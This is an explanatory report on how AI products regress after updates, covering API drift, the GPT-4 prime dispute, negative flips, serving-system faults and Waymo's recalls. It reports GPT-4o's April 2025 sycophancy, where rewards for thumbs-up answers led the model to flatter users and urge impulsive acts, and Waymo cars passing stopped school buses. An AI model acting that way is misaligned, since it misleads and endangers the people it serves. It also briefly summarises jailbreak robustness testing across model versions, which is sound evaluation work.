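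Confidence scores also changed, which matters to customers who use them to decide when a person should check an answer. In a test on 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the confidence of Microsoft's speech API rose by 31.7 points between 2020 and 2021 on the recordings where its answer stayed the same. Its accuracy fell from 82.7% to 81.1%. A customer who sent every answer below 90% confidence to a human checker would probably have sent fewer of them, even though the API was making more mistakes.

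Tests of IBM's speech API give evidence of an absolute decline in accuracy for some speakers. On 30,000 recordings of digits spoken in 15 accents, its accuracy was 98.3% in 2020, 91.2% in 2021 and 98.5% in 2022. Between 2020 and 2021, the gap between its best and worst accents grew from about 5 points to about 20. The best accent in 2020 was at least as good as the 98.3% average, so the worst can't have been much below 93%. In 2021 the worst can't have been above about 80%, because the best can't have exceeded 100%. Accuracy for at least one accent therefore fell by about 13 points or more, nearly twice the average loss. A customer who compared only 2020 with 2022 would have seen a slight improvement.

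Baidu's sentiment API gave identical answers throughout, and the APIs for recognising facial emotions barely changed. All these tests used public datasets, so customers with other kinds of input may have seen larger or smaller changes.

### The dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers

Lingjiao Chen, who led the HAPI study, applied the same approach to language models a year later. OpenAI offered dated snapshots of its models, so researchers could put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Many users already suspected that the model had got worse, and the paper seemed to confirm this.

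But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated the test with 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. They chose ones with no factor below 30 so that a model couldn't recognise them by a shortcut such as checking the last digit. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that neither version could test for primes and that only the default guess had changed.

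In a revised version of their paper, Chen, Zaharia and Zou added to the test 500 composite numbers chosen at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4 had apparently got worse after all, as its accuracy on the combined test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older model, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The choice of composites may explain most of this disagreement. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that labelled these numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the combined test, the same as the March version of GPT-4. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this shortcut. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou read eight of its answers, they found the reasoning mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. But Narayanan and Kapoor had noticed that the model tended to list possible factors without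 dividing by them. It also made mistakes on easy numbers, writing in one answer that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

The table shows how the result depends on the numbers in the test. The second and fourth rows are calculations from the published figures, and they assume that GPT-4 gave the same answers for the 500 primes in both versions of the paper.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
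|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 500 random composites | 70.4% | 99.8% |
| Both sets together | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Random whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 (11% prime) | 73.4% | 89.1% |

Testers would report a collapse in accuracy if they used only primes and a large improvement if they used only composites. On random whole numbers, average accuracy would rise by almost 16 points even though the model failed on nearly every prime, the rarer class. Testers can see what happened only if they include both classes and score each separately. They can then make a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each possible answer to inputs of each class. Here it would show that the June version called almost everything composite.

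The June version had also stopped working through the problem. Chen, Zaharia and Zou prompted both versions to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about 4. The same thing happened when they asked the models to count "happy numbers", which are defined by repeatedly squaring a number's digits and adding the results. GPT-4's accuracy on this task fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version got only 27.0% right and the June version 32.0%, so nearly all the decline came from the June version not following the instruction.

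Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. A chatbot acquires most of its capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training. Developers then adjust its behaviour with cheaper training called fine-tuning, which they repeat often. A change in behaviour over three months is therefore much more likely than a loss of capability. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) added that users might need slightly different prompts to get the old performance.

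The distinction may matter little to somebody who has built a product on the model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou also asked for computer programs and counted those that ran without editing. The June version did worse, partly because it added text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the code itself might still be correct. A person can easily delete the added text, but software that runs the reply automatically will crash.

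### Successive versions under attack

In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested successive language models with hostile inputs instead of ordinary questions. They later extended the study to 33 models from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. They measured how often an attack made a model misclassify a text, give an answer it should have refused (a jailbreak) or choose a false answer over a true one.

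Newer versions were not consistently more robust. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on the other two measures than the versions before and after it. GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o generally became somewhat more robust. In the Llama and Qwen families, many upgrades brought no improvement, and the Llama 3 models did much worse overall. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones.

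Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 weekly from January 2024 to catch small updates that kept the same version name. They found that these updates could make existing weaknesses worse. So a developer who has checked one kind of robustness on one version can't assume that the next version will be as robust, or that other kinds of robustness will improve along with the first.

### Predicting which answers an update will break

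If a company could predict which inputs a model would start getting wrong after an update, it could send those inputs to a human or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether such prediction is possible in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They used models with downloadable weights because the method requires internal probabilities, which are unavailable for closed models. Five of the updates they tested were between models of similar size in the same family. They treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case because the old model was so much weaker that it had few correct answers for the update to break.

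Each model answered the same questions from six benchmarks, two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong:

NFR = P(new model wrong | old model right).

Yan and colleagues divided by all test inputs instead, so their rates are lower for the same number of flips. Each cell of the table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, followed by the negative flip rate.

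| Benchmark | Qwen 2.5 → 3 | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | Qwen 2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 / 29.3% | −0.6 / 29.1% | +1.8 / 28.3% | +8.2 / 27.4% | +14.2 / 24.7% |
| GPQA (multiple choice) | +4.5 / 41.5% | +1.1 / 29.4% | +1.3 / 30.2% | +2.5 / 44.9% | +7.6 / 47.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | +3.1 / 2.6% | +4.8 / 8.1% | +12.7 / 23.6% | +9.2 / 4.2% | +35.6 / 4.9% |
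| MATH (mathematics) | +7.5 / 5.2% | +23.6 / 20.0% | +1.8 / 55.2% | +19.6 / 6.1% | +32.0 / 17.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 / 12.0% | +6.1 / 19.8% | +13.0 / 23.3% | +6.1 / 10.4% | +18.3 / 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.8 / 13.5% | +2.2 / 10.1% | +9.4 / 14.0% | +8.5 / 11.7% | +15.0 / 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 cases, but every update made some right answers wrong. On the 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, updating from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 made 365 right answers wrong and corrected about 428 wrong ones. Users would have noticed nearly 800 changes, while average accuracy rose by two points.

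Some of these flips are probably due to luck. The models' accuracy on GPQA was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that guesses correctly among four options has a 75% chance of guessing wrong the next time. Flips on GSM8K are more worrying because a model can rarely guess the answer to an arithmetic problem, but most of the flip rates there are much lower. Each model answered every question only once, always choosing the most probable next word, so the test can't separate questions that the old model reliably solved from those it only just got right.

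Sheng and Lu then looked for warning signals. The simplest is the new model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the option it chooses. For a longer answer, it is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (words or parts of words). Other signals compare the two versions. One of these, likelihood drift, is

drift = NLL_old(y) − NLL_new(y),

where y is the new model's answer and NLL is the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when a model finds a text unlikely. If the old model's NLL is 1.5 and the new model's is 0.4, the drift is 1.1, and the new model has given an answer that the old one would hardly have written. Similar signals compare the two models' probabilities for every likely next token, or their internal representations of the same text.

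To test whether a signal was useful, Sheng and Lu predicted the flips from the new model's confidence alone and from confidence and the signal together. They fitted each prediction on four fifths of the data and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth served once as the test set. AUROC measures how well the method ranks flips as riskier than answers that stayed right. The ranges cover the five same-family updates.

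| Benchmark | AUROC from confidence alone | Change from adding likelihood drift |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.82 to 0.85 | – |
| GPQA | 0.65 to 0.74 | – |
| GSM8K | 0.62 to 0.78 | −0.065 to +0.037 |
| MATH | 0.57 to 0.68 | −0.007 to +0.079 |
| HumanEval | 0.42 to 0.80 | −0.112 to +0.215 |
| MBPP | 0.62 to 0.79 | −0.023 to +0.103 |

No signal was best for every task. Confidence worked well for multiple-choice questions, and other measures of a single model's uncertainty rarely added anything. Comparisons between versions helped most often with harder mathematics and programming, although the best one depended on the update. Combining several was rarely better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu hypothesize that confidence works when correctness depends on a single choice, whereas a model can write a fluent program with high confidence and still make one fatal mistake. The programming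 results are uncertain because there were only 10 to 17 negative flips per update on HumanEval.

The old model's uncertainty only partly predicted which answers the update broke. On MMLU-Pro, its low confidence identified flips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, it did about as well as chance, at 0.44 to 0.64.

These tests included only questions that the old model had answered correctly, but that information isn't available to a deployed system. When Sheng and Lu included all questions, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Low confidence also marks many questions that the old model got wrong, where the update can't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some comparisons between versions were less affected. For the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, the AUROC of likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

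Sheng and Lu used these signals to try a selective fallback, which sends the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Sending back a random 10% would repair about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips repaired using a comparison between versions | Resulting change in accuracy | Flips repaired using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 → 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | −0.3 points | 40.0% |
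| Llama 3 → 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 0.0 points | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | +1.8 points | 0.0% |

Falling back to the old model repairs some answers but also loses cases where only the new model was right. The only clear gain, 1.8 points on HumanEval, is about three programs out of 164. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company would have to test them again on new data. It would also have to keep the old model running and, for any signal that compares versions, run both models on every request. Until better predictors exist, it is safer to save important inputs and rerun them on each new version before release.

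### A faulty model: GPT-4o in April 2025

Companies rarely explain failed updates in detail. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), after releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

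OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the company believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures and released the update. Within two days, it had concluded from early use that something was wrong. On 27 April it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation,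 and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

More data from the same A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the answers, and the model's fault was that it had become too good at pleasing them. An average across all conversations also gives little weight to the people whom flattery can harm most, such as those in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so drift in the inputs had made the missing test more important. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a rare kind of conversation could involve many of them.

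OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some users try versions before release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good. The account doesn't include a measure of how much more sycophantic the update was, so outsiders can't use it to compare the two versions.

### A faulty serving system: Claude in August 2025

A product can also get worse when nobody has changed the model, because the serving system can have faults. This system is the hardware and software that run the finished model, assign each request to a server and turn the model's probabilities into text. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in the system that serves its Claude models.

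- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, the system sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had configured for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the system distributed its load on 29 August made the problem worse, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.
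- **Missing words.** In late August, engineers removed an old workaround because they thought they had fixed the problem behind it. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes discarded the most probable next token. Whether this happened could depend on details as irrelevant as which operations ran before it, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

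The first fault affected 0.8% of requests, so it barely showed in an average. But the system usually sent a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so the same people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and taken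 measures against each.

Testing every class of input in a laboratory would not have caught the first fault, because the harm depended on which server handled a request rather than on its content. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. To find this kind of fault, a team would also need to record the server, chip and software configuration for each answer and compare accuracy across them, as it would across classes.

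### Telling the two apart

Developers can distinguish a faulty model from a faulty serving system by running the same inputs in a controlled setup that they know works and in the live product. If the new model does worse than the old one in the controlled setup, the fault lies in the model, and developers can restore the old one, as OpenAI did. If the model's answers are as good as before in the controlled setup but worse in the live product, the fault lies in the serving system. Replacing the model might not help in that case, because the same fault could affect the new one. Both checks detect only the faults that their tests measure, so tests without questions about sycophancy would have missed the fault in GPT-4o in either place.

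Outsiders can usually test only the finished product. The HAPI researchers could establish that IBM's speech recognition had declined in 2021, but not whether IBM had changed the model or another part of the system. Users have even less evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic published another postmortem after users had complained for months about Claude Code's performance.

Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip maker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Such complaints can alert a developer to a problem, but the developer can't locate it without comparing results on the same inputs.

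## Robotaxis and rare road situations

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. It regularly updates the driving software, and federal agencies publish documents about the software's failures, so outsiders can follow its updates more closely than those of most AI products. The cars crash less often than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly failed in a few uncommon situations, such as when a school bus stops to let children off.

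### A good record on average

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. The latest edition covers the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without anyone at the wheel through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
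| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that operators of driverless cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to the police. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, had made a similar comparison over 56.7 million miles.

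An independent analysis of fewer miles also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample there was small.

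If a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything, both analyses count those miles as safe. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove into construction zones on closed freeways in Phoenix. Yet the Arizona Daily Star's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction in NHTSA's data. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that such summaries can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases.

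### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus that was letting children off, then drove around the front of it and past the stop arm. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the local station WXIA-TV broadcast video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus.

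NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October based on one media report. Its investigators wrote in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very probably happened before. Waymo replied that month that it had since improved its systems, according to School Bus Fleet. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". But school buses make the same stops every school day, so they are a recurring part of the long tail.

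Waymo explained the cause two months later in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature that moves a car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on to clear the way.

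If this account is right, the August release made the cars perform worse than before in one rare situation. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating "increased rates" of cars passing stopped buses, so the company was evidently measuring the rate and had seen it rise. The release may not explain every incident, though. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counted six cases that the city's schools had reported since May, which suggests that at least one came before the release.

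Waymo decided on 30 October to correct the software without waiting for its next regular release, and updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then the Austin school district was also complaining. It had documented 19 cases since the start of the school year, including one in which a Waymo car drove past while a student was still in the road. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. The district published its videos on 1 December, after the 20th citation, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

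Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo in a letter whether it had stopped driving at those hours, whether it had fixed the software and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", but he gave no rate for Waymo or human drivers.

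The recall, which Waymo filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the November update, so the recall brought no new software. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, and said there had been no collisions.

The violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

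The immediate cause of this incident was different from the one in the recall. The car stopped, as it should have, and drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. This could still have happened if Waymo had completely fixed the fault from the August release. But the software should not have needed help to recognise a school bus with flashing red lights on a clear day.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, after Austin had documented 23 incidents, some of them since the recall, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall's remedy had worked. It did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to a passage quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo responded that it had made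 significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026 for failures in uncommon situations. The table compares them with the first.

| | School buses | Flooded roads | Freeway construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
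| Date of filing | December 2025 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Incidents listed | 12 citations | 1 | 13 |
| Software affected | 20 August to 5 November 2025 | March 2022 to April 2026 | March 2022 to May 2026 |
| Restriction before the remedy | None | No driving where and when faster roads were likely to flood | No freeway driving |

The flood recall began after an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down. Waymo restricted its service the same day and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. The company said it had limited access to faster roads where flash floods might occur, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues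 Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*. These limits were evidently not enough, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May when its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The construction recall followed failures in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) reports that one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs marking freeway ramps in Phoenix as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either not recognised the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted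 freeway driving again on 19 May. It told TechCrunch, in a statement quoted by EVwire, that it had "identified an area of improvement" and restricted its cars voluntarily.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The update was supposed to help the cars recognize construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow down near them. But on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and it suspended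 freeway rides in its other cities too, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

Only the school bus recall documents a decline in performance. Waymo traced that fault to one release, whereas the other two recalls cover all its software since March 2022, with no suggestion that an earlier version handled floods or closed lanes better. The freeway failures became visible after Waymo expanded its service to freeways, which it opened to public riders only in November 2025. That expansion changed the inputs to its software.

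Object recognition tests would not have found all these faults. The cars in the school bus recall slowed or stopped for the bus before driving on, and the car in Texas detected the water. A model could identify every school bus correctly and still fail to wait for any of them, so testers have to score what the car does next.

### Why total miles say little about one situation

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the school bus fault. A calculation from the research institute RAND helps to explain why so many miles gave so little protection. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate, the probability of driving n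 miles without a death would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ.

If robotaxis had the same death rate as human drivers, the chance of seeing no deaths would fall to 5% at about 275 million miles, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths do occur, it takes more miles to show that the rate is low. Measuring a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

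Waymo's cars have now driven nearly 275 million miles. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of one, fell, and died after another car hit them. Even if there had been no deaths over that distance, the record would only be evidence about the overall risk of death. How the cars handle one rare situation can be judged only from the miles on which that situation occurs.

Suppose that a Waymo car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles (an invented figure). At two million miles a week, the August release drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks from mid-September to mid-November, so it would have met about 1,800 stopped buses. If it illegally passed one bus in a hundred, it would have done so 18 times. Even if one in a hundred of those passes injured somebody, they would add only about 0.2 expected injury crashes to the 12 expected over that distance at Waymo's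 average rate, which would barely change the average.

A less frequent fault could go unnoticed for the whole life of a release. To rule out a failure rate of one bus in a thousand with 95% confidence, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 30 million miles on these assumptions, which is farther than the August release ever drove. Miles from earlier releases can't be added to the total, because the fault appeared only after the software changed. Waymo can collect encounters much faster by staging them on a test track or simulating them, if it knows which situations to test.

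### Has the software become more brittle?

Waymo's incident counts don't establish that its software is becoming more brittle, meaning that each version copes worse with unusual situations, though the recalls read in order might suggest it. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many stopped buses or closed lanes its cars have met, so the counts can't be turned into failure rates.

The fleet was also growing. It drove about two million miles a week in October 2025 and, according to Waymo, more than four million by March 2026. Crash counts can mislead when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data showed that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling.

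The fleet's growth also makes it harder to interpret NHTSA's finding that most school bus incidents came after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the recall query. The weekly figures imply that the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles in the first period and 45 million between mid-November and the end of February. If the cars had illegally passed 20 buses in the first period and 30 in the second, 60% of the incidents would have followed the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.7 per million miles.

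People were also looking harder for violations. The federal inquiry started from a single media report, and afterwards school districts, journalists and two federal agencies were collecting cases. Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles, so a district without them could have had as many violations and documented far fewer. The counts also differ in scope. Waymo linked 12 citations to one software fault, while the districts counted every illegal pass they knew of, whatever the cause.

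Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. This is only moderate evidence against growing brittleness, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation doesn't lead to a citation unless a camera or police officer records it.

The evidence that the repairs were incomplete is much stronger, since a few failures after a fix are enough to show that the problem persists. Cars passed school buses after the November 2025 update and entered a freeway construction zone after the June 2026 update. It is still unclear how many of the later school bus failures came from the fault that Waymo said it had fixed, and NHTSA's query is meant to find out.

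Four kinds of data would show whether the software itself has got better or worse around school buses:

1. the number of stopped buses that the cars met under each release, from the cars' own recordings
2. the number of those encounters in which a car failed to stop or drove on too early, with the same definition throughout
3. the cause of each failure, including wrong answers from remote assistants
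4. the results of running the old and new releases on the same recorded encounters in simulation

With only the first two, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 encounters per release, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If the cars meet one stopped bus every 10,000 miles, each release would have to drive 47 million miles, which takes nearly three months at four million miles a week. The simulations would need fewer encounters because both releases would face the same buses, but a simulated bus and its passengers have to react realistically when the new release behaves differently from the car in the recording.

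Waymo must already have some of these figures. Its engineers noticed the rising rate in October 2025, and its safety board examined how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. NHTSA can demand such data, and in December 2025 it gave Waymo until 20 January to document similar incidents and explain its response. To judge whether the repair worked, the agency would also need data on the encounters in which the cars stopped and waited correctly, which no school district reports.

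## How class-level assessment locates weaknesses

As with Waymo's school buses, class-level assessment requires counts of successes as well as failures, for every class and for both the old and new versions of a model. A team can carry it out in six steps:

1. Fix the inputs before looking at any results. This means choosing a labelled test set with enough examples of each rare class, and the perturbations to test, which are controlled alterations such as blur or noise.
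2. Measure accuracy on each class, with the original inputs and with the perturbed ones.
3. Calculate a confidence interval for each result.
4. Run both versions on the same inputs and count the flips within each class.
5. Check which wrong answers have replaced the right ones.
6. Repeat any important comparison on fresh inputs.

### Three birds and two versions

Suppose a team tests two versions of a bird classifier on 1,000 photographs and then on blurred copies of them. The table gives two confusion matrices for each version, with invented numbers.

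| Photographs | Old: mallard | Old: gull | Old: heron | New: mallard | New: gull | New: heron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mallards | 540 | 48 | 12 | 564 | 30 | 6 |
| 300 gulls | 30 | 258 | 12 | 21 | 273 | 6 |
| 100 herons | 6 | 14 | 80 | 6 | 16 | 78 |
| 600 mallards, blurred | 480 | 90 | 30 | 516 | 72 | 12 |
| 300 gulls, blurred | 60 | 216 | 24 | 45 | 243 | 12 |
| 100 herons, blurred | 10 | 24 | 66 | 10 | 42 | 48 |

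The new version raises average accuracy from 87.8% to 91.5% on the original photographs and from 76.2% to 80.7% on the blurred ones. Mallards and gulls improve in both conditions, but accuracy on blurred herons falls from 66% to 48%. A team that looked only at averages would miss this drop and release the new version. A test without blur would miss the problem too, because accuracy on the original herons falls only from 80% to 78%.

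The 95% confidence interval for blurred herons runs from 57% to 75% for the old version and from 38% to 58% for the new one. The intervals overlap slightly, but this is a poor guide to whether the difference could be luck, because both versions classified the same photographs. McNemar's test accounts for this by comparing the number of flips in each direction. Suppose the fall consists of 23 negative flips and 5 positive ones. If the two versions were equally good at blurred herons, each of the 28 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 tests.

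The team has made six comparisons, three classes in two conditions, so at least one is more likely to show a difference by chance than a single comparison would be. A simple correction multiplies the probability by six, which still gives only about 0.5%. For the original herons, suppose there were 7 negative flips and 5 positive ones. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 77% of the time, so the two-point fall is no evidence of a decline.

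The confusion matrix also shows that all 18 additional mistakes on blurred herons are "gull". The new version answers "heron" for only 72 blurred photographs, compared with 120 for the old one, but 67% of those answers are correct, up from 55%. It may therefore still be able to recognise blurred herons but need more evidence before it answers "heron". The team can check this by measuring how well each version's probability for "heron" ranks herons above other birds. The team should also look at the 23 photographs that flipped, in case ambiguous labels caused part of the drop.

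The team noticed the herons because their decline stood out, and a difference picked out for its size is probably exaggerated. The final test therefore needs new photographs, all of blurred herons. About 60 give an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 18 points. For a true fall of 9 points, the same chance requires about 260, assuming the same share of photographs flip.

### Measuring the change with fewer queries

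A customer of a commercial API can run the same assessment, but the company charges for every query. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) developed MASA, an algorithm that reduces this cost by making fewer queries. It doesn't reduce the labelling work, because the customer must already have the right answers. The customer also needs the API's old confusion matrix.

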